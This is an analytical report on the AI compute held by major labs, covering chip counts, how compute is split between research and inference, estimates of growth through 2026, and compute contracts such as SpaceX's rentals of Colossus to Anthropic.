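The strongest evidence concerns Microsoft, which has told investors it is adding about a gigawatt of capacity every quarter. Zitron cites a Bloomberg report from September 2026 that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 GW were centred on AI chips. In August, Zitron and the Guardian had reported, based on a source familiar with the company's capacity, that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI chips, mostly H100s and H200s. Zitron calculates that these amount to 1.993 GW, close to Bloomberg's figure. Microsoft's chief executive,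 Satya Nadella, has said the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in.

The two power figures support each other less than they seem to. Even if all 2.2 million chips were H100s, they would need about 3.2 GW of IT power, including servers and networking. Zitron's 1.993 GW is only about 900 watts per chip, so it may cover little more than the chips themselves. Zitron also could not establish whether the count includes the chips Microsoft provides to OpenAI.

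The number of chips is more informative. If a fifth of them were Blackwells, they would provide about 2.9 million H100e. Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and the same share of all the compute Nvidia had sold by the end of that year would be about 2.7 million H100e. On these rough numbers, by August 2026 Microsoft was running about as much compute as it had bought by December 2025. That implies a lag of two to three quarters between buying chips and running them, which is longer than Epoch AI's central assumption but much shorter than "years". If the count leaves out OpenAI's chips, the lag is even shorter.

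A typical lag of years is also inconsistent with known data centres. At the end of 2025, the two Colossus sites, Amazon's sites in Indiana and Mississippi, and the four largest surveyed sites that serve OpenAI together held about 2.2 million H100e. Nvidia and Google had sold only about 1.6 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2023. Most of the compute at these eight sites must therefore have been in chips less than two years old.

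Some companies could still take much longer than others to put their chips into use. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of an industry in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest are used almost immediately. If this were true of the world's stock, about 11 million H100e would have been running at the end of 2025, slightly fewer than with a uniform lag of two quarters. Epoch AI also argues that long delays would eventually reduce chip sales, since buyers will not keep paying for hardware they cannot use. Sales were still growing in late 2026, although Amazon's early purchases show that buyers will accept some delay to secure supply.

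If Zitron is right about the warehouses, the labs' share of running compute is higher than 38%. With 11 million H100e running, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone would have used almost a third.

Companies could also build too much even if every chip is in use today. Heim points out that overbuilding is expensive and that nobody can forecast demand precisely. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis suggested that the large GB300 clusters arriving that year would test whether the shortage could last. It had not ended by October, when a B200 rented for $6.01 an hour, close to March's record of $6.11 and 40% above January's low, according to 龙 in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”*. Amazon's cloud division told its chief executive in 2023 that it would no longer be short of capacity by 2027, but it now expects demand to exceed its capacity that year too.

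## How do the labs divide their compute between research, training and serving customers?

A lab uses part of its compute to improve its next model and the rest to run existing models for customers, which brings in money for more chips but does not improve the models by itself. Two labs with the same number of chips can therefore have very different amounts of compute for research. Research, including training, took about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 and probably close to three-quarters of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026.

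### OpenAI

Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference, after giving research a larger share in 2024. The table shows the spending behind this conclusion. The inference figures are OpenAI's total cloud bill minus its research spending.

| OpenAI's compute spending | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | $5 billion | $8 billion | 1.6 times |
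| Inference | $1.8 billion | $8.3 billion | 4.6 times |
| Total | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 2.4 times |

Research fell from 74% of the total to 49%, even though OpenAI spent more on it. The 2025 research figure is uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI article used a projection of about $9 billion, which would make research 55% of the total.

These are averages over a whole year, and inference was growing much faster than research, so the research share was probably below the year's average by December 2025. If both kinds of spending grew steadily, research would have been about 38% of the total by then, or 47% using the $9 billion projection. But growth may not have been steady, because a popular product can cause a sudden jump in inference.

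### Experiments and final training runs

Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of the $5 billion it spent on research compute in 2024. The other 90% paid for experiments at various scales, basic research, generating artificial training data, and training models that OpenAI never released.

To get this figure, Epoch AI took OpenAI's total compute spending from press reports and estimated what it would cost to train each model that OpenAI released from April 2024 to March 2025. That period is a quarter later than the spending period because a lab pays to develop a model before releasing it. The estimate excludes "derisking runs", the trial runs that prepare for a final one.

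The institute later repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. It calculated the cost of each final run as follows:

cost = operations in the run ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and the factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For example, a run of 10²⁵ operations on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, would take about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation and cost about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour.

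| Developer | Research compute spending | Period | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |

Final runs were a minority in all three cases, although OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either Chinese company. The differences between the percentages are less reliable. A large part of MiniMax's figure comes from Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but this is too low because the research total still includes work on them. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending seems to cover only compute bought from other companies, not research on its own machines.

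The evidence is inconclusive on whether companies behind the frontier spend a larger share on final training runs. They might, because they can copy methods that others have already tested, but MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not.

The percentages are shares of spending, not of calculations. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers fix the problems. If OpenAI's experiments achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of the calculations, compared with 10% of the spending, which is still a small part of the total.

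The size of a final training run is therefore a poor guide to how much research compute a lab uses. Epoch AI argued that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's spending on research compute was rising at the time, and GPT-5 probably cost more than GPT-4.5 to develop, including experiments.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives more recent evidence. Compute cost the company $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Most of this went to research and development, and Downing reports an estimate that less than a third went to serving customers.

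Companies' accounts do not use the categories "research compute" and "inference", so two accounting lines have to stand in for them. One is *cost of revenue*, which is what a company spends to deliver the products it sells. For Anthropic, this is mostly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion for the half-year. If all of it was compute, serving customers took 27% of the $8.9 billion, which agrees with Downing's "less than a third".

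The other line is *research and development expense*, which covers experiments and training but also researchers' pay. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, but that cannot be right if its whole compute bill was $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion is more likely Anthropic's total research and development expense, including staff. Subtracting the cost of revenue from the compute bill gives a better estimate of research compute, about $6.5 billion.

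The $6.5 billion estimate for research compute could be too high or too low. Cost of revenue can include customer support and payment fees, which would mean that serving customers took less compute and research took more. But a company may record the compute that serves free users as a marketing cost, and its staff also use its models for work unrelated to research. Both would make the true research figure lower. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 suggest that cost of revenue is at least mostly compute, since about 81% of it went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

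#### Research took a growing share

The prospectus also has enough data to estimate the division a year earlier. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of its $376 million revenue, or about $0.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it spent $5.6 billion, four times as much as in the same quarter of 2025, which implies about $1.4 billion for that earlier quarter. Kahn reports that cost of revenue rose 135% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, which implies about $1 billion in the first half of 2025.

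| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion | 14 times |
| Compute cost | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 3.8 times |
| Cost of revenue | $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion | 2.4 times |
| Remaining compute, mostly research | $1.3 billion | $6.5 billion | 4.9 times |
| Remaining compute as a share of the total | 56% | 73% | – |

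Epoch AI's 2025 estimates roughly agree with the first column. If the Claude models that cloud companies serve brought in 20 to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue and used about 10% of its compute, then all inference used 40 to 50% of its compute, which leaves 50 to 60% for research.

The share of Anthropic's compute that goes to research thus seems to have risen while its revenue grew 14-fold, whereas OpenAI's share fell during its rapid growth a year earlier. One likely reason is that OpenAI serves around a billion people, many of whom pay nothing, while about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage. Since Anthropic was probably using more than twice as much compute for research as for serving customers, its usage limits in early 2026 were partly a result of how it chose to divide its chips.

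Anthropic reports a measure it calls "compute efficiency", which is its revenue divided by its infrastructure costs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) shows that this ratio rose from about 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio is easy to misread because the costs include research, so a lab could raise it by doing less research. Anthropic's ratio rose even though it spent more on research, because its revenue grew even faster.

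### How much research compute is that?

Applying these shares to the totals for the end of 2025 gives a rough estimate of each lab's research compute. For OpenAI, it is half of 1.74 million H100e, or about 0.87 million. This is 5 to 7% of the world's running compute, depending on how long chips take to enter use. Recalculating OpenAI's total for each delay as well narrows the range to 5 to 6%.

The table assumes that research and inference cost the same per H100e and that 16 million H100e were running worldwide. Anthropic's range uses the two half-year shares above because the end of 2025 falls between those half-years.

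| Lab | Total (million H100e) | Research share | Research compute (million H100e) | Share of the world's running compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, average split for 2025 | 1.74 | 50% | 0.87 | 5% |
| OpenAI, split extended to December | 1.74 | 38–47% | 0.66–0.81 | 4–5% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 56–73% | 0.67–0.87 | 4–5% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Less than 62% | Less than 1.0 | Less than 6% |

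OpenAI had nearly 50% more compute than Anthropic, but the two may have had about the same amount for research. This comparison depends on Anthropic's total, which is uncertain. If Anthropic had only 0.85 million H100e, near the bottom of the plausible range, its research compute would have been about 0.5 to 0.6 million. The disagreement over whether to count the chips that cloud companies use to serve the labs' models matters less here, because those chips do inference and not research.

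The table gives only an upper limit for DeepMind because it includes the chips that ran the Gemini app and the summaries in Google Search, though it leaves out those that ran Gemini for Google Cloud's customers.

If the five labs together used half to two-thirds of their compute for research, that would be 3 to 4 million H100e, or about a fifth to a quarter of the world's running compute. Final training runs would be a much smaller part. If OpenAI still used a tenth of its research compute for final training runs in 2025, those runs used an average of about 90,000 H100e over the year, roughly half a percent of the world's running compute. A single run can use far more than that for a few months, because labs do not spread their training evenly over the year.

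### Where research and inference overlap

Some research compute goes to inference, because a lab's researchers also run trained models. For instance, when a lab uses a model to write artificial training data, the chips do the same kind of work as when the model answers a customer. Epoch AI counts the researchers' inference as research because of its purpose.

Reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the successful attempts, also depends heavily on inference. The model has to write out each attempt before learning from it. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from existing text. Epoch AI assumes that chips usually reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in the earlier stage and less than 20% in reinforcement learning. A lab that does more reinforcement learning therefore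 gets fewer calculations from the same research budget.

AI agents that write code or run experiments for a lab's own researchers are harder to classify. Their work resembles what the lab sells to other companies' programmers, and the same chips can do both. Counting by purpose puts the agents' compute under research, but a lab that measured inference by the tokens its models produce would group it with customer use.

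The compute a lab uses for inference can also contribute to another lab's research. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models on them, a practice called distillation.

These distinctions would matter if governments tried to slow AI development by changing how labs use their compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. If a lab crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to other work, such as inference and new applications. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends "compute allocation minimums" that the government would adjust as models become more capable. Under either policy, a lab could keep much of its automated research going if the rules counted its internal agents as ordinary inference.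 The AI Futures Project also suggests letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. This rule would avoid the problem because it restricts the agents themselves.

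## Is the labs' compute growing faster than the world's?

The five labs' combined compute grew about 4.2-fold in 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimates, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled. Much of that gap depends on the estimation method. If each lab's growth is calculated the same way for both years, the five together grew about 3.4-fold, hardly faster than the world's stock. Anthropic is the clearest exception, and evidence from 2026 suggests it has kept growing faster than the industry.

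| Lab | End of 2024 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 276,000–485,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 214,000–775,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 145,000–298,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 124,000–480,000 | 996,000 | 4.0 times |
| xAI | 203,000 | 171,000–237,000 | 615,000 | 3.0 times |
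| All five | 1,466,000 | – | 6,127,000 | 4.2 times |

These estimates cover chips that were running, so they should be compared with the world's running compute, not with chip sales. Makers had sold about 6.7 million H100e by the end of 2024, and that total had been growing by roughly 38% a quarter. If chips start running a quarter after they are sold, about 4.9 million H100e were running at the end of 2024 and 16 million a year later, 3.3 times as many. On these figures, the five labs' share of running compute rose from 30% to 38%.

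### How much of the lead survives?

OpenAI's compute grew because its electrical capacity rose by a factor of 3.2, from 0.6 GW in 2024 to 1.9 GW in 2025, and its compute per watt rose by a factor of about 1.4 as it added Blackwell chips. Whether the gigawatts include cooling has little effect on this growth estimate, because the same mistake in both years would cancel out. Rounding matters more, because the 2024 figure could be between 0.55 and 0.65 GW. Including the smaller rounding error for 2025, OpenAI's compute could have grown by a factor of 4.1 to 5.1.

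Epoch AI's spending model gives a lower estimate, with OpenAI's compute growing 3.2 times, from 506,000 to 1.64 million H100e, which is no faster than the world's. OpenAI's cloud bill grew 2.4 times, and the rest of the increase comes from the model's assumption that the price of compute fell from about $2.30 to $1.70 per H100e-hour.

The two methods disagree mainly about 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI was spending about $10.2 billion a year. If that paid for only 386,000 H100e, OpenAI was paying about $3.00 per H100e-hour, when one-year contracts for an H100 had fallen to the low $2s. But $3 was a normal price in 2023, and OpenAI may still have been paying for contracts it signed then. The power figures are therefore the better guide, although OpenAI's true growth could well have been less than fourfold.

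OpenAI also clearly pulled ahead in only one year. In 2024 it grew at nearly the same rate as the combined stock of Nvidia chips and TPUs. Its compute rose 3.7 times, from about 103,000 H100e to 386,000, while the combined stock rose 3.6 times. This comparison is imprecise because OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023, 0.2 GW, is a rounded figure that could stand for anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW. Epoch AI acknowledges that there is too little data to establish stable trends.

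#### Anthropic

The 5.7-fold growth in Anthropic's compute is calculated from two estimates made in different ways. The 2025 estimate is based on OpenAI's memo about Anthropic's electrical capacity. No capacity figure exists for 2024, so Epoch AI starts from the $2.5 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud compute that year. It estimates that by December 2024 the company was spending at an annual rate of about $3.6 billion and paying $1.95 per H100e-hour, which gives 209,000 H100e.

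Anthropic's reported spending in 2025 was only 2.7 times its 2024 level, and its Amazon bills support that figure. Where's Your Ed At, citing a source with direct knowledge of the billing, reports that Anthropic spent $1.35 billion on Amazon's cloud in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Annualized, the 2025 spending is 2.6 times the 2024 total, and the full-year multiple was probably somewhat higher because spending was still rising.

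Compute can grow faster than spending if prices fall. If the price Anthropic paid for compute fell by the same 26% assumed for OpenAI, its spending at the end of 2025 would have been enough to rent about 850,000 to 950,000 H100e. That is 3.7 to 4.5 times its compute a year earlier, depending on how much of the growth in spending came late in 2025. Anthropic's compute would still have grown faster than the world's, but by much less than the published factor implies.

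A large prepayment could make this calculation too low. Where's Your Ed At quotes a report that Anthropic burned $5.6 billion in 2024, and that more than half of it went on a one-off payment for access to data centres. That payment was larger than Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year, so the bill cannot include all of it. If the payment was for compute that Anthropic used in 2025, and the reported spending for 2025 leaves it out, Anthropic's compute grew faster than its spending implies.

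#### DeepMind, Meta and xAI

For the labs inside Google and Meta, the growth factors combine an estimate of the parent company's chips with a guess about how the lab's share of them changed. Google's running compute grew by a factor of 3.6, from 0.96 million to 3.42 million H100e. DeepMind's factor is slightly higher because its assumed share rose from 44% to 46%. Google did not disclose how it divided its compute in 2024, and Epoch AI calls its range for that year "a fairly unprincipled guess".

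Meta's running compute grew 3.1 times, less than the world's. Its lab's compute grew fourfold because the lab's assumed share of Meta's compute rose from 45% to 52% and because of the 90,000 H100e of rented capacity. The higher share fits Meta's shift towards frontier AI during 2025. SemiAnalysis attributes a surprisingly small part of Meta's compute in 2024 to the lab, which would make the lab's growth even faster. But the lab's predecessor had a cluster of 100,000 H100s, so the lab's compute in 2024 cannot have been very low.

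The evidence for xAI is the most direct, and it doesn't show xAI's compute growing faster than the world's. Colossus 1 had 100,000 Hoppers running by September 2024 and another 100,000 by February 2025. The main uncertainty is how many of the second 100,000 were running at the end of December 2024, which Epoch AI estimates at 40 to 95%. Using the later estimate of 635,000 H100e for the end of 2025 would raise xAI's growth only to 3.1 times.

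The table compares the published factors with ones that use the same method, or the same share of the parent's chips, in both years.

| Lab | Published growth | Growth with a consistent method | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.5 times | 3.2 times | Cloud spending in both years |
| Anthropic | 5.7 times | 3.7–4.5 times | Cloud spending in both years |
| Google DeepMind | 3.8 times | 3.6 times | Constant share of Google's running chips |
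| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 4.0 times | 3.1 times | Constant share of Meta's running chips, no rentals |
| xAI | 3.0 times | 3.0 times | Known data centres, as published |
| All five | 4.2 times | About 3.4 times | Sum of the above |

The consistent figures are not necessarily more accurate. They leave out OpenAI's own disclosure of its capacity, and they are based on the assumption that Meta's change of priorities did not affect how it divided its chips. The true total is probably between the two, in which case the labs' compute grew faster than the world's in 2025, but by at most about a quarter.

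### Spending and capacity in 2026

Anthropic's spending on compute has accelerated sharply since then, from about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $5.6 billion in the second and $9.9 billion in the third. In November, Josh You of Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

Anthropic's growth has varied around that average. Its spending grew nearly sixfold in 2024 and 2.7-fold in 2025, if the prospectus and the earlier press reports measured the same thing. If it spends only as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion, more than 4 times the 2025 total.

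In testimony, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its planned compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion, about 3 times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple as a result, because newer chips provide more compute per dollar. That would be faster growth than the world's compute, which grew 2.6-fold over the latest year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. But rental prices rose during 2026, so any contracts OpenAI signed that year may have bought less compute than the long-run trend in chip prices would suggest.

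#### Why Anthropic's bill overstates its growth

Higher prices affected Anthropic. It spent $5.0 billion, about half of its third-quarter bill, on compute under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this compute costs "significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic named the short-term compute as one of the two main reasons for its operating loss that quarter.

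Anthropic has not disclosed the difference in price, but Google's deal with SpaceX gives an idea of what fast access can cost. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips. If these are Blackwells, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. That is nearly 3 times what OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025, and nearly twice the October 2026 market price of a B200, which is about $2.40 per H100e-hour.

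These prices allow a rough estimate of how much Anthropic's capacity grew between the end of 2025 and the middle of the third quarter. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's long-term contracts cost as much per H100e-hour as its compute did at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Growth over about seven and a half months |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending, annual rate | 3.3–3.7 times |
| Anthropic's capacity, if short-term compute cost $2.40 per H100e-hour | 2.4–3.1 times |
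| Anthropic's capacity, if short-term compute cost $4.50 per H100e-hour | 2.1–2.5 times |
| World's compute, growing 2.6 times a year | 1.8 times |

Anthropic's capacity thus grew considerably more slowly than its spending, but still faster than the world's. This result depends little on how much compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If it had less, it must have been paying more per H100e, so the same spending also implies less compute in 2026.

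Known data centres account for part of this growth. Anthropic began renting Colossus 1, with about 280,000 H100e, in May, and Amazon added around 200,000 H100e to the Project Rainier campus in Indiana during the first half of the year. Together, these two additions would have increased Anthropic's compute by about 40%. Anthropic also added CoreWeave as a supplier in April and signed expansions of several gigawatts with Amazon and Google, although most of that capacity will arrive over several years.

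#### Capacity at the end of 2026

In May, Epoch AI cited third-party forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW of electrical capacity by the end of 2026. To reach that, OpenAI's capacity would have to grow 2.6 to 3.2 times during the year, roughly in line with its spending plan and its growth in 2025. Allowing for more efficient chips, Epoch AI estimated that compute would likely grow about fourfold.

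The same forecast looks ambitious for Anthropic, which would have to grow from about 1.4 GW to 5 GW. The spending estimates above imply that it had 1.9 to 3.1 million H100e in the third quarter. At the efficiency of its 2025 fleet, that much compute would need roughly 2.2 to 3.6 GW, or less if many of the chips were newer. Anthropic would therefore have to increase its capacity by at least 40% in under five months, and might have to more than double it.

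### How xAI became a landlord

Some of Anthropic's new compute came from SpaceX, a competitor. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, with lower fees in May and June while the capacity came online. The agreement runs until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes.

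Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, which would be about $6.20 per H100e-hour if it covered only Colossus 1. The actual price is lower because Anthropic also gets an undisclosed part of Colossus 2. If Anthropic pays the same rate as Google, its payments cover about 380,000 H100e, including about 100,000 in Colossus 2.

SpaceX has since signed more customers:

- Google began renting its 110,000 chips in October 2026.
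- Reflection AI, a start-up that develops AI models, agreed to pay $150 million a month.
- Anthropic signed a second agreement. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, put its two agreements together at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity.

At full delivery, these deals would bring SpaceX about $4.2 billion a month, or $50 billion a year, as much as OpenAI planned to spend on all its compute in 2026. They were already changing SpaceX's finances. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the company's AI business earned $7.6 billion in the third quarter, more than its satellite internet service, Starlink. That figure also includes xAI's own products and the coding company Cursor, which SpaceX acquired in 2026. At the full monthly fee, Anthropic's first agreement would account for about half of the $7.6 billion.

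#### What xAI keeps

Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at the two Colossus sites in mid-2026, and that xAI had about 1.1 million of those left after SpaceX rented out Colossus 1. The 1.1 million is nearly twice what xAI had at the end of 2025, but it does not subtract the Google and Reflection deals, Anthropic's second agreement, or any part of Colossus 2 that Anthropic rents under its first agreement.

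Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027. The table subtracts the known rentals from that total, assuming that every customer pays Google's price and that SpaceX has delivered everything it has agreed to rent out.

| Colossus 2 in early 2027 | Compute (million H100e) |
|---|---|
| Forecast total | 1.80 |
| Anthropic, first agreement (part outside Colossus 1) | −0.10 |
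| Google | −0.28 |
| Reflection AI | −0.05 |
| Anthropic, second agreement | −0.56 |
| Left for xAI | About 0.8 |

On these assumptions, xAI would have only about 30% more compute in early 2027 than at the end of 2025, not counting what it rents from others. The result is sensitive to the price of Anthropic's second agreement. At $2.40 per H100e-hour, that agreement would cover more than 1 million H100e and leave xAI about 0.3 million, half of what it had at the end of 2025. SpaceX could also delay some deliveries or expand Colossus 2 further. In each case, xAI's compute has probably been growing more slowly than the world's, even though SpaceX's total compute has been growing quickly.

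Most of these rentals have little effect on the five labs' combined share. When Anthropic takes over Colossus 1, its compute rises by about 280,000 H100e and xAI's falls by the same amount. The Google deal has the same kind of effect if the chips go to DeepMind, but Google could use them for its cloud customers instead. Only the Reflection deal clearly moves compute out of the group. Adding up the growth each lab announces without subtracting what xAI gives up would therefore overstate the five labs' combined growth.

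### Signed, cancellable and delivered capacity

Anthropic's long-term contracts cover far more compute than it has received so far. An amendment to its prospectus on November 2 put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. A second amendment, on November 10, raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

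Earlier totals were much lower, partly because the October prospectus left the overall figure blank and others had to add up individual deals. Parekh cited a count of $517 billion in September, and a month later reported that the draft prospectus implied as much as $750 billion, including up to $150 billion of deals Anthropic was still negotiating. The rise from $517 billion to $900.9 billion is therefore a poor measure of how much capacity Anthropic added that autumn.

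The commitments say little about capacity in any one year, because the payments are spread over nearly two decades.

| Anthropic's compute contracts | Amount |
|---|---|
| All commitments and leases, with payments until 2045 | $900.9 billion |
| Payments due before the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |
| Payments due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Cost of compute used in the third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion |

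About half of the total is due after 2030. The $70.7 billion due in the first year is 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter bill, so its signed contracts alone do not keep its spending growing fourfold a year. It can still add short-term compute, as it did in 2026. Anthropic seems able to pay what is due soon. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

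Some of the money will also buy things other than chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) notes that some of Anthropic's power contracts last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. These contracts secure electricity for several generations of chips, but Anthropic will have to pay for the later generations separately.

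#### Contracts that may not be fulfilled

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the first amendment is conditional or can be cancelled. Some of these deals depend on the supplier obtaining financing, facilities or approvals. The remaining commitments, about $682 billion, are firmer. The conditional deals have little effect on Anthropic's growth over the next year, because only $4.3 billion of their payments falls due by September 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors' figures.

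The $895.4 billion total excludes another $150 to $175 billion of expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic could therefore spend more or less than that total.

The SpaceX agreements pose a more immediate risk. Either company can give notice on the first from January 2027 and on the second from March, so Anthropic could lose all of this capacity by the end of May. At Google's price, the two agreements would supply about 0.9 million H100e at full delivery, nearly as much as Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. SpaceX has good reason to keep such a large customer, but it may want the chips back for xAI, and Anthropic may want to leave once it has cheaper compute.

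#### Contracts that have not started

Signed capacity can take years to arrive. By June 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) describes a deal that secures Anthropic up to 5 GW from Amazon in return for more than $100 billion over a decade. Amazon aimed to bring roughly 1 GW of Trainium capacity online in 2026, a fifth of the maximum.

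Another large lease will not deliver any chips until 2027. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that a new company funded by several banks and the investment firm Blackstone will buy $63 billion of chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses if Anthropic defaults. Anthropic plans to replace its short-term rentals with cheaper capacity as dedicated data centres open under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. Its compute could then grow faster than its spending, the reverse of what happened in the third quarter of 2026.

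OpenAI's commitments are also very large, but there is less information about when they fall due or which of them it can cancel. Parekh put OpenAI's compute deals at $750 billion in September 2026. CoreWeave, one of its suppliers, has disclosed $22 billion of contracts signed with OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI has also added suppliers, signing with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026.

OpenAI internally forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 GW by the end of 2027, its electrical capacity would grow about 2.5 times a year from the end of 2025, compared with 3.2 times in 2025. The forecast is for operating capacity, so OpenAI will reach it only if its suppliers finish the data centres and find enough power in time.

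## How long can the labs outgrow the rest of the industry?

If OpenAI and Anthropic keep quadrupling their compute every year while the world's compute triples, they will have about 80% of the world's compute by late 2030. They would reach that share about two years sooner if the world's growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year. After that, the labs could grow only as fast as the whole industry adds chips. A shortage of money or chips could slow them well before then.

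### The headroom formula

Josh You of Epoch AI set out this argument in May 2026. *Headroom* is the share of the world's AI compute that the labs do not yet use and could still take over. Each year, the labs' share changes by their own growth factor divided by the world's, so the time until they reach a given ceiling is:

years left = ln(ceiling share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(lab growth ÷ world growth)

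Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. In You's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, close to the 18% they probably had at the end of 2025. Their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, so their share rises by a third each year. It doubles in 2.4 years and reaches 80% in 4.8 years. The table shows the results for different starting shares and growth rates.

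| Labs | Present share | Lab growth per year | World growth per year | Years until the share doubles | Years until it reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 4 times | 3 times | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 4 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| All five labs | 38% | 4 times | 3 times | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| All five labs | 38% | 4 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 | 1.6 |
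| Either group | Any | 3 times | 3 times | Never | Never |

The 80% ceiling is only illustrative, but it is reasonable because Chinese companies' own chips, Meta's recommenders, and Google's advertising and other internal work made up about 17% of running compute at the end of 2025, and the labs are unlikely to take over much of that. The exact ceiling also matters fairly little. If the five labs' compute grew fourfold a year and the world's total grew threefold, their share would rise from 38% to 60% in 1.6 years and to 100% in 3.4 years.

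The ratio of the growth rates matters much more, but it is poorly known for the five labs together. If the labs' compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year and the world's 3.3-fold, as in 2025, their share would reach 80% in about three years. With the lower estimate of 3.4-fold for the labs, it would take two decades or more. The argument is stronger for OpenAI and Anthropic alone, because evidence from 2026 suggests that both are still outgrowing the world.

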